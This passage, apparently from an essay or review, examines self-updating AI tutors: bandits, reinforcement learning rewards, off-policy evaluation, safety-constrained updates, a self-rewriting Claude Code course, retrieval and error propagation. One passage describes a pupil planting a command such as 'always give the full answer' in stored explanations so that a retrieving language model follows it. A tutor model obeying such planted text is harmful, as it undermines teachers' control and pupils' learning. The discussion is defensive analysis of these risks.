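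The result supports data-driven redesign, but it doesn't establish how much human interpretation contributed. Liu and Koedinger argue that it was critical, because a program that copied the discovered split would have left squares alone and wouldn't have changed the hints. But they didn't include a third group using such an automatic version, so we don't know whether the redesigned tutor, which beat the old one, would also have beaten a self-updated one.

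The researchers also raised the learning rate for circle and square skills, from 0.03 in the old version to 0.05 in the new, to keep the total time similar. Tracking more skills meant more practice, and the teachers would take part only if every student had the chance to finish. By the equations above, the higher rate cuts the run of correct answers needed from six to five. The researchers chose 0.05 to suit the school timetable, which no fitting program would have done, and an automatic refit would have overwritten it without any sign that it had a purpose.

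An earlier redesign of this kind also did well. Slides from LearnLab (2019), a learning-research centre at Carnegie Mellon, report that students using a revised geometry tutor reached mastery in 25% less time and did better on the skills the redesign targeted. Such studies, however, usually focus on material where the data have already suggested a problem. In *Evaluating a Data-Driven Redesign Process for Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, Lyu, Borchers and colleagues (2026) instead chose material by topic, redesigning four of the 65 problem sets in MathTutor, a middle-school tutor. Using logs from 103 earlier students, they identified a hidden skill in reading graphs (estimating a value between two labelled grid lines) and found that the tutor should treat operations with negative terms separately. For one of the four sets, the data supported no change to the skills. The team also rewrote hints,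 added problems and changed how the tutor selected them.

They then tested the result with 123 students in five schools. Each student used both versions, for three sessions of 20 to 25 minutes each, in random order. Among the 95 students whose test scores the team could analyse, the average gain was 21 percentage points with the original tutor and 20 with the redesigned one. Practice time was short, and the tests contained no questions on reading between grid lines, so the study may have missed a benefit. Students spent more time actively working in the redesigned tutor, 39 minutes compared with 32 in the original.

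Lyu and colleagues also report, in an analysis they label exploratory, that students "mastered more knowledge" with the redesigned tutor. Students' total estimated mastery across all skills was about a quarter higher because the redesigned tutor gave practice on five more skills. The average per skill was nearly the same in both versions, at 68% and 66%. A program making these changes to increase total estimated mastery would have recorded a clear success and kept them.

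## Learning from students how to teach

Refitting a student model changes how much practice students get. A tutor can also revise its teaching policy by trying different explanations, hints or problem orders and giving later students more of whatever seemed to work. The designers decide what counts as working, as they did with the early self-improving tutors, and most problems with these updates come from that decision.

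### Shifting students towards the better explanation

Suppose a tutor has shown each of two explanations of common denominators to 20 students. Twelve solved the next problem after explanation A, and nine did after explanation B. The tutor could now give everyone A, but a gap of three students could easily be luck. It could keep splitting students equally, but then half would get what is probably the worse explanation.

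*Thompson sampling* is a compromise between the two. For each explanation, the software keeps a probability distribution over its true success rate. If every rate was equally plausible at the start (a uniform prior), A's 12 successes and 8 failures give a distribution called Beta(13, 9), with a mean of 59%. B's record gives Beta(10, 12), with a mean of 45%. When the next student arrives, the software draws one random value from each distribution and shows the explanation with the higher value. Because the distributions overlap, it sometimes shows B, but it shows A about 82% of the time, which is also the probability, on this evidence, that A is better.

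The system then updates the distributions with the result. If the next student sees A and succeeds, the chance that the following student gets A rises to about 86%. If the student fails, it drops to about 78%. After hundreds of students, nearly everyone gets the better explanation, as long as the true success rates stay the same. These algorithms are called *bandits*, after the gambler's problem of choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts.

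Each of these steps is a self-update and, as with Elo-style ratings, a person can only approve the terms in advance. The terms here are the list of explanations, the measure of success and the minimum share of students assigned to each version.

In practice the success rates do change, which can make a bandit's estimates badly wrong. Suppose explanations A and B are equally good. In September the tutor gives each to 50 students, and by luck A gets 27 successes and B gets 23. The calculated probability that A is better is then about 79%, so in October the tutor gives A to 80 students and B to 20. By then the class has had more lessons, and 70% of students succeed with either explanation, so October's results are no evidence for A. But A's total is now 83 out of 130 (64%) and B's is 37 out of 70 (53%), and the calculated probability that A is better has risen to about 93%. Comparing students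 only with others from the same week would avoid this error, but the simple version of the algorithm doesn't do this.

Students can supply the candidates themselves. In 2016 Williams and colleagues described AXIS, which used machine learning to choose among explanations that learners had written. This is attractive because the supply of explanations grows with the number of students. But the choice can only be as good as the score it is based on. If students rate the explanations, the system will favor the ones they like, which may not be the ones that teach them best.

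### Where reinforcement learning has helped

A bandit algorithm rates an explanation by what happens immediately afterwards, but much of teaching has delayed effects. A hard problem now may help the student only several problems later. *Reinforcement learning* can account for these delays. The software observes a state (here, usually the student model), takes an action, such as setting a problem, and sometimes receives a numerical reward. It searches for the policy that yields the most reward over the whole sequence of actions.

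The idea is older than Kimball's integration tutor. Richard Smallwood tested a teaching machine of this sort on students for his 1962 dissertation and found preliminary evidence that its policy changed as data accumulated. Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill tell this history in *Where's the Reward?*, their 2019 review of the field. They found 41 experiments comparing a policy learned from data with another way of ordering instruction. In just over half, the learned policy did significantly better than every alternative.

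The successes were concentrated in a few kinds of task. For foreign vocabulary and other flashcard learning, learned policies did better in 11 of 14 studies. Psychologists have good models of how people forget isolated facts, and learning one word hardly affects learning the next. For content whose parts depend on one another, such as fractions, no study found a clear advantage. Learned policies did fairly well at the narrower task of choosing whether a student should study a worked example or solve a problem.

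Weak baselines also explain some of the successes. Of the 24 studies that found a benefit for at least some students, 17 compared the learned policy only with random ordering or with other policies that nobody had shown to be good. Only three of the 15 classroom studies found a significant overall advantage, and four more found one for lower-performing students. So the evidence is weakest for a better route through the mathematics curriculum, which is what a school would most want from a self-updating tutor.

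The reviewers' main recommendation is to let theories of learning restrict what the algorithm may choose. For example, research suggests that beginners should see worked examples before they solve problems alone. An algorithm could then learn only when to switch from examples to problems, instead of searching every possible order. This also makes oversight easier, because a teacher can understand and approve a rule about when to switch.

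### Training language-model tutors on simulated students

A language model can produce unlimited hints, so recent work trains the model to write the ones that help. Training with real students would require enormous numbers of them, so developers have mostly used substitutes. *AdaTutor* (Ambati, Srivastava and Chaturvedi, 2026) describes two tutors from 2025. Scarlatos and colleagues scored candidate replies using a teaching rubric and a prediction of whether the student would answer correctly. TutorRL was trained over several turns of conversation to balance a student's success at the task against good teaching practice.

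AdaTutor learned entirely from simulated students. At each point in a conversation, a language model wrote six replies, each using a different strategy, such as giving a hint, working through a similar problem or asking the student to explain their reasoning. A second language model played the student and attempted the original problem ten times after each reply. If one reply led to more correct answers than any other, it became a training example.

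On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the simulated students initially solved 4.3% of the problems. After up to five turns with a tutor that gave only hints, they had solved 8.4%. They reached 7.3% with requests for self-explanation and 66.4% with worked examples. With the trained tutor, which opened with a worked example 80.5% of the time, they reached 72.7%. Hints helped much more on a set of multiple-choice science questions, raising the score from 14.4% to 41.7%.

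These figures show that the method finds replies that make a simulated student succeed, but they are weak evidence about teaching. The training score counts success on the same problem immediately after help, which puts strategies that leave the thinking to the student at a disadvantage. A simulated student also doesn't get bored, and a hint may work because of the effort a real child puts into it. Letting such a tutor revise its hints for real pupils on this evidence would be unwise, but the tutor could reasonably suggest hints to test in a proper trial.

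Real students play different roles in some of the recent work. In *TeachLM*, Perczel, Chow and Demszky (2025) fine-tuned language models on 100,000 hours of sessions between students and human tutors. Transcripts show what real students say, but imitating a tutor's words doesn't by itself show which of them led to learning.

Chung, Zhang and colleagues, in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), used reinforcement learning only to choose the order of practice problems, while a chatbot answered questions. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Personalized AI Tutors Can Help Students Learn*, students on a five-month Python course at ten Taipei high schools were randomly assigned to the personalised order or a standard one. The Hechinger Report says close to 800 students took part. Both groups had the same chatbot, so the comparison isolates the effect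 of the sequence. Students from less elite schools appeared to benefit more. But everyone had volunteered for an optional course and many were highly motivated, so The Hechinger Report rightly doubts whether the result would apply to pupils who are behind.

### When practice scores and exam scores disagree

The clearest evidence on rewards comes from a trial in which no tutor updated itself. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school access to tutors built on OpenAI's language model GPT-4. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, students practised, and then they took a closed-book exam on similar problems without AI.

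The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three conditions for the practice period. One group had only textbooks and notes. The second could also use GPT Base, a chat window much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which received the correct solution and common mistakes from teachers, and instructions to give hints, not the answer. The table shows the textbook group's average scores and, for the other two groups, that average plus the tutor's estimated effect.

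| Condition | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% relative to the textbook group and lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and had no detectable effect on exam scores.

Suppose a bandit were choosing between GPT Base and textbooks, with practice success as its reward. If we treat the scores as success rates, 100 students in each condition would produce 42 successes with GPT Base and 28 with textbooks. Thompson sampling would then send about 98% of students to GPT Base, the condition that harmed them. With exam success as the reward (27 for GPT Base and 32 for textbooks), it would send about 78% to textbooks, a less decisive split because the exam difference is smaller. Practice scores tempt designers partly because they arrive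 at once and show large effects.

If GPT Tutor had been a third option, the bandit would have chosen it based on practice scores, with no harm on average. But GPT Base's mistakes held down its practice scores. When the researchers repeatedly asked it the students' most common question, "What is the answer?", it was correct only 51% of the time. Bastani and colleagues estimate that, on problems GPT Base always solved correctly, it raised practice scores by 36 percentage points and GPT Tutor raised them by 34, a difference well within the margin of error. Later language models make fewer mistakes in school mathematics. With a more accurate model, practice scores might not distinguish a tutor that gives hints from one that hands out answers, and nothing in those scores would lead a system free to edit GPT Tutor's instructions to keep the ban on giving answers.

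GPT Base's mistakes don't seem to explain its users' worse exam results. Its logical errors on a practice problem greatly reduced students' scores on that problem, but made little difference to their scores on the matching exam problem. The researchers concluded that students had mainly used it as a crutch and missed the thinking that practice is for. They inferred this from patterns in the data, since they didn't randomly vary how students used the tool.

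Asking students wouldn't have exposed the problem. Those who used GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done significantly better on the exam. A tutor rewarded for student ratings could therefore have made the same mistake as one rewarded for practice scores.

Even the exam in this trial is an imperfect reward. Students took it in the same session as the practice, so it measured what they could do alone shortly afterwards. It can't show whether either tutor affected what they remembered a month later.

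### Choosing a better reward

Designers can write a more careful reward formula, but it may contain teaching decisions that nobody intended. *Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* (2026) proposes a formula that gives no reward for a wrong answer. For a right answer, the reward is the problem's difficulty minus that of the easiest problem. The aim is to give students the hardest problem they can still solve. The expected reward is (d − d_min) / (1 + e^−(a − d)), where a and d are the ability and difficulty ratings described earlier and d_min is the lowest difficulty available.

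Suppose the easiest problem is rated −3. For a strong student with an ability of 2, the formula gives the highest value to a problem the student has a 75% chance of solving. For a weak student with an ability of −2, that chance is only 36%. The exact figures depend on the assumed scale, but the pattern arises because the formula gives almost no reward for problems near the bottom of the scale, even when students solve them. A teacher reading "reward difficult successes" would probably not expect this pattern. The paper describes the reward as a way of finding the right level of challenge, not as a direct measure of learning.

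Other designs add several goals together. *Access Timing as Scaffolding* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to decide when students may use generative AI. Its reward has a large bonus for completing a task, a small penalty for time, and three terms based on theories of learning, including productive failure, the idea that struggling before getting help can be useful. This is better than rewarding completion alone, but somebody has to decide how much a minute of struggle is worth compared with a finished task, and the algorithm will optimize for that number even if it is wrong. *Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities* reports that its model compared favourably with two other strategies when learning gains, the number of assignments and dropout were considered together. A school that cared mainly about one of the three might prefer a different strategy.

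Speed is a particularly poor reward. The 2019 review describes a tutor that learned to minimise the time per problem and succeeded, which it could have done by choosing quick problems. *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, a randomised experiment with more than 6,000 middle-school students in Hamilton County, found that students with AI support attempted fewer questions but answered them more accurately. An algorithm rewarded for the number of questions attempted would have dropped the AI support, while one rewarded for accuracy would have kept it. The researchers also tested the students a week later on practised and unpractised material, and those results are a much better basis for deciding whether to keep the support.

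The best reward for most tutors would probably be whether students can answer a question without help days or weeks later. This worked for a German vocabulary tutor that the psychologist Richard Atkinson built in 1972 to help students remember words on a delayed test. Its students scored 108% better than students who were given words in random order, while students who chose their own words scored 53% better. In school mathematics, a delayed result is harder to credit to any one hint, as it would have been in SIFT. Updates would also become slower, perhaps monthly, and students who left before the test would be missing from the data. But a slow update based on delayed answers is safer than a nightly one based on the wrong measure. A delayed test would also reduce the algorithm's reward for answers that students learn to coax out of the tutor.

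### Estimating a new policy from old records

Before a tutor tries a new policy on anyone, the software can use its records to estimate how well the policy would do. This is *off-policy evaluation*, and the standard method is importance weighting. It gives more weight to students whose treatment resembled what the new policy would have done:

estimated average result = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ) / n

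Here r is a student's result, and w is the new policy's probability of choosing the treatment the student received, divided by the old policy's probability of choosing it.

Suppose the old policy randomly gives hints to 80% of students and worked examples to 20%, and the new policy would reverse these proportions. Among 100 past students, 40 of the 80 who got hints and 14 of the 20 who got examples passed a later test. Each student with a hint gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and each student with an example gets 0.8/0.2 = 4. The estimated pass rate under the new policy is (40 × 0.25 + 14 × 4)/100, or 66%, compared with 54% under the old one.

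The estimate now depends heavily on 20 of the 100 students. If 12 of those 20 had passed instead of 14, the estimate would have been 58%, eight percentage points lower.

The problem gets much worse with a sequence of decisions, because the method multiplies the weights. After ten choices, a student who got ten worked examples has a weight of 4¹⁰, or about a million, but only one student in ten million would have had that sequence. Most other weights are close to zero. By a common rule of thumb, a million students' records would give about as much information as eight students taught directly with the new policy. If the new policy only raised the share of worked examples from 20% to 30%, the same records would give about as much information as 545,000 students taught directly. Old data can therefore support a series of small changes much better than one large change.

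Importance weighting fails if the old policy never tried the proposed action, because calculating the weight would involve dividing by zero. Many tutors follow fixed rules and always respond to the same situation in the same way, so their logs contain no evidence about the alternatives. A company that wants to use this method has to build some randomness into its tutor before collecting the logs, and record the probability of each action.

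The method also assumes that future students will resemble past ones. An alternative is to simulate the new policy using several different models of how students learn, and accept it only if it does well in all of them. Doroudi and colleagues tried this with a fractions tutor, and several models predicted that their new policy would do better. In the experiment with real students, it made no significant difference. They later found that the students differed from those in the old data and that the problems had come in a different order.

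Estimating the wrong quantity is also a mistake, even if the estimate is accurate. The review describes an educational game for which Mandel and colleagues used importance weighting to choose a policy. Players completed more levels under that policy than under a random one or one that an expert had designed, but this doesn't necessarily mean they learned more.

### Allowing a change only when harm is unlikely

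An algorithm that picks the policy with the highest estimate will often pick one whose estimate is too high by chance. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), propose a different rule. The user defines a measure of harm, g, which is above zero when a new policy is unacceptable, and a tolerated probability of error, δ. The designers must then build an algorithm that satisfies

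Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

where D is the data and a(D) is the policy the algorithm produces from it. If δ is 0.05, the algorithm may return a harmful policy at most 5% of the time.

To achieve this, the software uses one part of its data to choose a promising candidate policy and the other part to test whether that candidate is safe. If the test can't establish safety with enough confidence, the algorithm returns "no solution found" and the old policy stays in place. The test needs separate data because a candidate tends to look good on the data used to select it.

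Thomas and colleagues ran two experiments, neither involving a tutor. The first tested the rule on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, where a policy sets insulin doses and harm means more low blood sugar. An ordinary algorithm that used importance weighting often chose policies that increased low blood sugar, even though its reward penalised this. Over 200 trials, the constrained algorithm never did, and it still found improvements using between one and five months of data. The second experiment applied the framework to predictions of university grades for 43,303 students in Brazil. It kept the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points of each other, with about 95% probability.

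The Bastani trial shows roughly how the rule would work for a tutor. Let g be the fall in exam scores compared with textbooks. GPT Base would fail easily. GPT Tutor would also fail, because its estimated effect was −0.4 percentage points with a standard error of 1.3, so even after a trial with nearly a thousand students, a fall of about 2.5 points remains possible at the 95% level. If the rule allowed a fall of up to three points, GPT Tutor would pass and GPT Base would still fail. A strict rule can therefore block almost every small update, and a school can loosen it only by stating how much harm it would accept. People should decide that limit, and whether to expose students to the trial at all.

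GPT Base would have passed if harm had been measured by practice scores. The rule doesn't protect against a bad proxy, and Thomas and colleagues say that it doesn't cover undesirable behaviour the user never considered. A limit on average harm can also miss harm to a minority, as with the simulated slow learners in knowledge tracing. The framework allows a separate limit for each group, but each group then needs enough data of its own.

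Frequent updating weakens the guarantee further. A 5% risk may be acceptable for a single change, but a tutor that ran the procedure every week of a 36-week school year, using fresh data each time, could have up to an 84% chance of making at least one harmful change. Keeping the risk for the whole year at 5% would require a limit of about 0.14% for each update, which takes far more data than a limit of 5%.

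## Updating the teaching material and knowledge base

A teaching policy chooses among stored explanations and problems, so even a good policy can't help much if that material is wrong or out of date. A tutor can also add to the material or rewrite it, which language models have made easy. The most fully described example is a course about software, where material goes out of date much faster than it does in a subject like fractions.

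### A course that rewrites itself

*Agentic Education* (Naboulsi, 2026) describes CC-SELF-TRAIN, a course in using Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for writing and editing software. Claude Code is also the tutor and teaches from the course's 50 lesson files. Each of the ten modules has five versions for different projects, such as building a personal website. Another 22 reference documents describe the tool's features. Tools like this change every few days, and Naboulsi found tutorials that referred to outdated features within days of publication.

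Suppose a new release adds an option to "hooks", which are scripts that Claude Code runs automatically at set moments. The course then updates itself in six steps:

1. The software compares the release that the course last covered with the latest one and finds a gap.
2. It downloads the changelog, the developers' list of changes, and keeps the entries about features they added, changed or removed. It skips bug fixes.
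3. It looks up "hooks" in a fixed table, which points to module 5 and a reference document.
4. It researches the new option through a web search, the official documentation or the changelog itself.
5. It writes a new step for module 5, in the tone that module uses, and revises the reference document.
6. It checks the structure of each changed file and restores the old version of any file that fails.

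In lesson files, the software may only add steps, and it puts them just before the checkpoint at the end of the module. The course records a learner's place as a number such as 7.3, so a new step inserted early in module 7 could send a returning learner to the wrong place. Adding steps at the end avoids this and keeps the new text together, where a reviewer can easily find it.

But a rule against editing old steps also prevents the software from correcting them. If a release renames a command that step 3 teaches, the software can only add a correction at the end of the module. The learner will try the old command first and find that it doesn't work. Mistakes from earlier automatic updates also stay in place, and the modules can only get longer, much as SIFT kept adding rules.

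The append-only rule doesn't cover the reference documents, which the software edits in place because learners don't work through them step by step. But in the later modules the tutor sends learners to these documents instead of explaining everything itself, so someone halfway through a module could find that the lesson and the reference document disagree. It would probably be better to keep each learner on one version of both until the end of a module, and let a person edit old steps between versions.

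The six steps run in two modes. In the automatic mode, if the course is out of date when a learner starts, the software updates the files for that learner's project and begins teaching without anyone approving the new text. In the bulk mode, a maintainer updates all five projects, reviews the results and then saves them to the course. The automatic mode is faster, but the first person to read the new step is a learner, who may not know enough to spot a mistake. Naboulsi warns that an error could reach all new learners until the maintainer intervened. The system collects no central usage data, so the maintainer would have to rely on complaints to find the error. Running the bulk update after every release and holding it for review would keep the course nearly as current, but would require a review every few days.

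### What the tests and the pilot covered

The course's automatic tests check that every project has all ten modules, that the numbering is right, that each module has the prescribed teaching tone, and that all five versions list the same features. A new step could pass all these tests and still say that a hook runs after Claude Code edits a file, when it runs before. Naboulsi acknowledges that the tests don't establish whether generated lessons are correct or teach well, and that nobody has measured how often the updates introduce errors.

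The test for matching features is also poorly suited to the automatic mode. It should fail if an update adds a feature to the list in only one of the five project modules. The update's own verification step checks only numbering, checkpoints and the markers for when the tutor should pause.

In a pilot, 27 software engineers from one organisation volunteered to take the course and rated their own skills before and after. Their average rating rose from 2.97 to 3.81 on a five-point scale, with gains on all ten questions. Their average rating for setting up a hook rose from 1.96 to only 3.04, about the middle of the scale. The participants knew that Naboulsi had designed the course, there was no control group, and nobody tested their skills. The pilot also didn't compare updated lessons with old ones, so it provides no evidence about the effect of self-updating.

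### How a tutor finds stored material

CC-SELF-TRAIN's tutor always knows which lesson file to open. A tutor with thousands of stored passages has to search for relevant ones, a process known as *retrieval*. A common method turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a pupil asks something, the software turns the question into a vector too and compares the two:

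similarity = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

Here q is the question's vector and p is the passage's. The result is close to 1 when the two vectors point in nearly the same direction. The software copies the most similar passages into the language model's instructions, and the model uses them to write its reply. One new passage can therefore change what thousands of pupils read, even though the model stays the same.

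This formula measures whether a passage is about the same thing as the question, not whether it is true. If a question has the vector (0.6, 0.8), a correct explanation at (0.8, 0.6) has a similarity of 0.96, while a false one at (0.65, 0.76) scores above 0.99, perhaps because it repeats the pupil's wording. Real vectors contain many more numbers, but the formula has the same weakness with them.

Designers can restrict which passages a tutor retrieves. Happe, Fuchß and colleagues (2025), in *An Experience Report on a Pedagogically Controlled, Curriculum-Constrained AI Tutor*, built a programming tutor for 14-to-16-year-olds whose course files label each passage as a task, hint, explanation, misconception or solution. The software identifies the kind of help a pupil wants and retrieves passages with the matching label. The language model is instructed to use only the stored material and never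 to reveal solutions. The design also lets teachers inspect and correct the files. An automatic update could weaken the protection against revealing solutions if it labelled a solution as a hint.

Happe and colleagues claim that their design eliminates hallucinations, the false statements that language models make with apparent confidence. They evaluated it by surveying 13 students and teachers on whether they found the tutor useful and easy to use, which can't support that claim. Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025) found evidence against it in a similar setting. In *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?*, they examined GPT-4's feedback on a statistics mock exam held in January 2024. Although the model had the correct solutions and scoring guidelines, about 7% of its 2,389 messages contained errors, counting anything that might mislead a first-year student. Students received about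 34 messages each, so on average two to three were flawed.

### How the store gets worse

An error in a live reply usually affects one conversation, but if the tutor saves the reply, it can show the same error to every later pupil who asks a similar question. It may also use the saved passage to write new ones. If 5% of new items contain an error of their own, and each item also inherits any error in the stored item it builds on, then without review 5% of the first generation and 40% of the tenth will be wrong. Real models would sometimes correct an inherited error, so this is closer to a worst case than a forecast. Copies of an error also make it harder to recognise, because a person or program checking one passage against the store will find others that agree with it.

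Material can be true and still conflict with the curriculum. *VeriMath* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes questions for Vietnam's Grade 12 mathematics course. One question asked for the equation of a plane through a given point and line. The solution multiplied two vectors to find the plane's direction, and a reviewer objected that the presentation didn't match the standard high-school treatment. The calculation was correct, so checking the answer wouldn't have revealed the mismatch.

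Outside sources are another risk. CC-SELF-TRAIN's research step can use a web search, although Naboulsi found that web tutorials quickly go out of date. For a software course, the official documentation should take priority, and a person should review any update based only on a search result before it is applied.

Users can also make a knowledge base worse, often without meaning to. *The Role of Self-Improving Tutoring Systems in Fostering Pre-Service Teacher Self-Regulated Learning* (Huang, Dias and colleagues, 2022) describes nBrowser, which helps trainee teachers plan lessons and recommends web resources based on what earlier users did. The design assumes that users' collective choices will become nearly optimal over time. That seems optimistic, since the paper notes that novice teachers often lack the knowledge to plan lessons well. If early users choose an attractive but poor resource,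 the system can recommend it to more people, whose visits then count in its favour.

Some pupils will submit bad explanations on purpose. If a tutor adopts any pupil-written explanation that gets 20 votes, one class can put a joke into everybody's lessons. A pupil could also submit a command, such as "always give the full answer", which a language model might follow when the tutor retrieves it. Kimball could exclude guesses from his integration archive because his program could identify them. Software can't check written explanations as reliably, so a person should read pupils' text before a tutor retrieves it for other pupils.

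### How often AI-written material is wrong

Nguyen and colleagues provide the best recent comparison between automatic checks and expert judgment. In their system, a language model writes a question and then checks it under separate instructions. The question must pass three checks in a row, with up to three repairs allowed. The question in one draft was where a curve has slope −3, and the answer given was 0.5. The checker found that the right answers were 4 and −4. It rejected the next draft because it gave only −4, and the third draft added the condition that x is negative.

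These repairs are useful, but many of the questions still weren't ready to use. The researchers tested two small language models on 50 requests each, and 47 of each model's drafts passed the automatic checks. Teachers then reviewed 44 questions from one model and 39 from the other, and judged about 56% ready to use. They rated roughly 95% mathematically correct, so most of the rejected questions were at the wrong level or unclear. The teachers' most common specific complaint was an invalid problem statement, such as one with a missing condition. At these rates, a company that relied on the automatic checks alone would release about 20 unready questions in every 47.

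Other error rates vary widely. *Validity of AI-generated multiple-choice questions in medical education*, a review of 71 studies found in searches up to February 2026, reports a range from under 1% to 45%. Part of the variation comes from what researchers count. In *Beyond Final Answers* (Gupta, Reddig and colleagues, 2025), reviewers rated 90% of algebra conversations with several ChatGPT models as good tutoring, but found only 56.6% entirely correct. An error rate of 7% per message could produce a similar figure, because only 56% of eight-message conversations would then be free of errors. The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones should do better.

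The lowest figure comes from a trial of Google's tutoring model LearnLM in five British schools. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM team and Eedi, 2025) reports five factual errors in 3,617 messages, or 0.1%. Human tutors approved, edited or replaced every message before a pupil saw it. But the count comes from a later review of only the 926 messages they had edited or replaced. It leaves out any errors in the messages they approved, so 0.1% is probably too low.

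People also write faulty problems. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports that an AI-assisted review found errors in 42% of the 350 problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark for AI systems. AI can therefore be valuable for checking material even where it shouldn't have the final say.

The evidence on how much errors harm learners is mixed. *Can learners navigate imperfect generative pedagogical chatbots* (2025) used a statistics chatbot that, according to Stevens News, its makers had programmed to make some mistakes. Most learners struggled to detect these even with reading materials and the internet, and undetected errors reduced learning. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, however, learners whose mathematics feedback was always wrong still gained more than those who got no feedback. They were more confused and took longer, but they rated their feedback as more useful than learners with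 accurate feedback rated theirs. This is another reason not to let pupils' ratings decide which hints a tutor keeps.

### A false hint and the controls that might stop it

Suppose the fractions tutor finds that many pupils answer 2/6 to 1/4 + 1/2, and writes a new hint, "Use the bigger denominator for both fractions." The hint works for this sum, because 1/2 becomes 2/4 and the total is 3/4. It also works for 1/3 + 1/6, but it fails for 1/2 + 1/3, which needs sixths. Of the 36 pairs of different denominators from 2 to 10, the rule works for only eight.

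An automatic check could easily miss this error, because the hint doesn't give away the answer and leads to the right result on the problem that prompted it. Testing the hint on three random pairs of denominators would expose the error more than 99% of the time. But if the software takes its test problems from the same lesson, and one denominator in each is a multiple of the other, the hint will pass every time.

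Asking a language model to review the hint might help, but only somewhat. *The promise and limits of LLMs in constructing proofs and hints* (2025) compared an AI grader with human experts on explanations of logic hints. The AI gave the explanations an average of 2.47 out of 4 for how well they presented smaller goals, while the experts gave them 1.66. Repeating a question works mainly against random slips, and won't help if the model consistently applies a false rule. MindShift, an education site from the broadcaster KQED, describes a 2024 study by Pardos and Bhandari that used repeated answers to reduce ChatGPT's mistakes. The error rate fell from 27% to 2% in college algebra, but only from 29% to 13% in statistics.

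The next control is a *source record*, a file stored with each item to show where it came from. VeriMath's records link a question to the original request, the reference questions it drew on, the checker's decisions and any repairs. For the fractions hint, the record might list the model and its version, the date, the pupils' answers and one web page. The record alone doesn't catch the error, but the software will reject the hint at this stage if the tutor's rules require a textbook or curriculum document behind every general statement about arithmetic. If the rules accept any web page, the hint goes through.

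A teacher then reviews the hint, and could well accept it if it appears next to 1/4 + 1/2 and is the fortieth approval of the afternoon. Experts miss such errors. The Vietnamese plane question offered 5x − 2y − 3z = 0 as the correct option and −5x + 2y + 3z = 0 as a wrong one, but both equations describe the same plane, since each is the other multiplied by −1. Two reviewers rated the question mathematically correct and rejected it for other reasons. A 2026 paper by Menze, Radović and Seidel, cited in *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026), concludes in its title that AI assistance increases flaws in multiple-choice questions through automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion too readily. The review screen should therefore show the hint with several sums, including 1/2 + 1/3, and prompt the teacher to apply it before approving it.

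Teachers' time is limited, but software can at least remove the worst material before they review it. *Scalable Human–AI Workflow for Middle School Math Question Creation* describes a filter for the 5,634 multiple-choice questions that GPT-4 wrote. The filter was 92% accurate at removing questions that experts considered beyond repair, but only 82% accurate at telling usable questions from those that needed revision. It can therefore reduce the number of questions teachers have to review, but it isn't accurate enough to approve the remaining ones on its own.

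If the teacher accepts the hint, the tutor can still put it in *quarantine*. Only a small share of pupils see it, and the software may not use it to write anything else. In the first lesson it will look like a success, because pupils who follow it get their sums right. The damage appears only when they reach 1/2 + 1/3 and write answers such as 2/3. A one-week quarantine could end before that lesson, so its length should depend on when pupils meet problems that really test the idea. (Working out whether the hint caused the wrong answers takes a proper comparison between groups of pupils.)

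Quarantine also helps the tutor find faulty problems. If pupils who do well on everything else tend to get a new problem wrong, the stored answer may be wrong. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) used this kind of correlation to flag 50 suspicious questions in tests for AI systems. Expert review of these uncovered 16 invalid questions that an earlier systematic revision had missed. The test-takers were language models, but a tutor could calculate the same statistic once enough pupils had tried the problem.

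The last control is an expiry date, after which the tutor stops using an item unless someone renews it. This gives a reviewer another chance to catch the hint, this time with months of pupils' answers to later problems as evidence. If the software automatically renews whatever pupils use most, the hint will stay in use. The expiry date could depend on the Claude Code release that a lesson describes for CC-SELF-TRAIN, and on the next curriculum revision for school mathematics.

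Suppose the tutor released the hint from quarantine in March and a teacher notices it in June. By then the software has used it to write 12 practice problems with worked solutions. Deleting the hint leaves those solutions in the store, so the tutor could retrieve one the next day and teach the same rule again. If the source records list which items each new item was made from, staff can find and withdraw all 13 at once. A separate log of which pupils saw them would let teachers review common denominators with those pupils.

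## Changing the language model behind the tutor

Review and quarantine can keep a false hint from reaching pupils, but the base model still generates every reply in a conversational tutor. If that model changes, the tutor may check answers differently, praise more freely or give away solutions, even if nobody has edited its hints, teaching rules or instructions.

### Who can see a change and who can stop it

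The company that provides a tutor's language model, such as OpenAI, can alter it. The tutor's developer can also switch to another model, as Khan Academy has done. Or the tutor can change itself, by retraining the model on its own conversations or by rewriting the instructions and memory that the model reads before it replies. Only this last kind of change is a self-update, because people decide on the others. An approval process for self-updates, however strict, doesn't cover changes the provider makes.

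| Change | Who knows about it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The provider alters the model | The provider, and the developer if the provider announces it | The provider; the developer can avoid it if the provider offers a fixed version |
| The developer moves to another model | The developer, and schools if the developer tells them | The developer |
| The tutor retrains or rewrites itself | Possibly nobody, unless the software logs the change | The developer, if the software waits for approval |

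If the model changes, a school can usually only stop using the tutor, regardless of who is legally responsible for the changed model, and the school may not know that it has a reason to stop.

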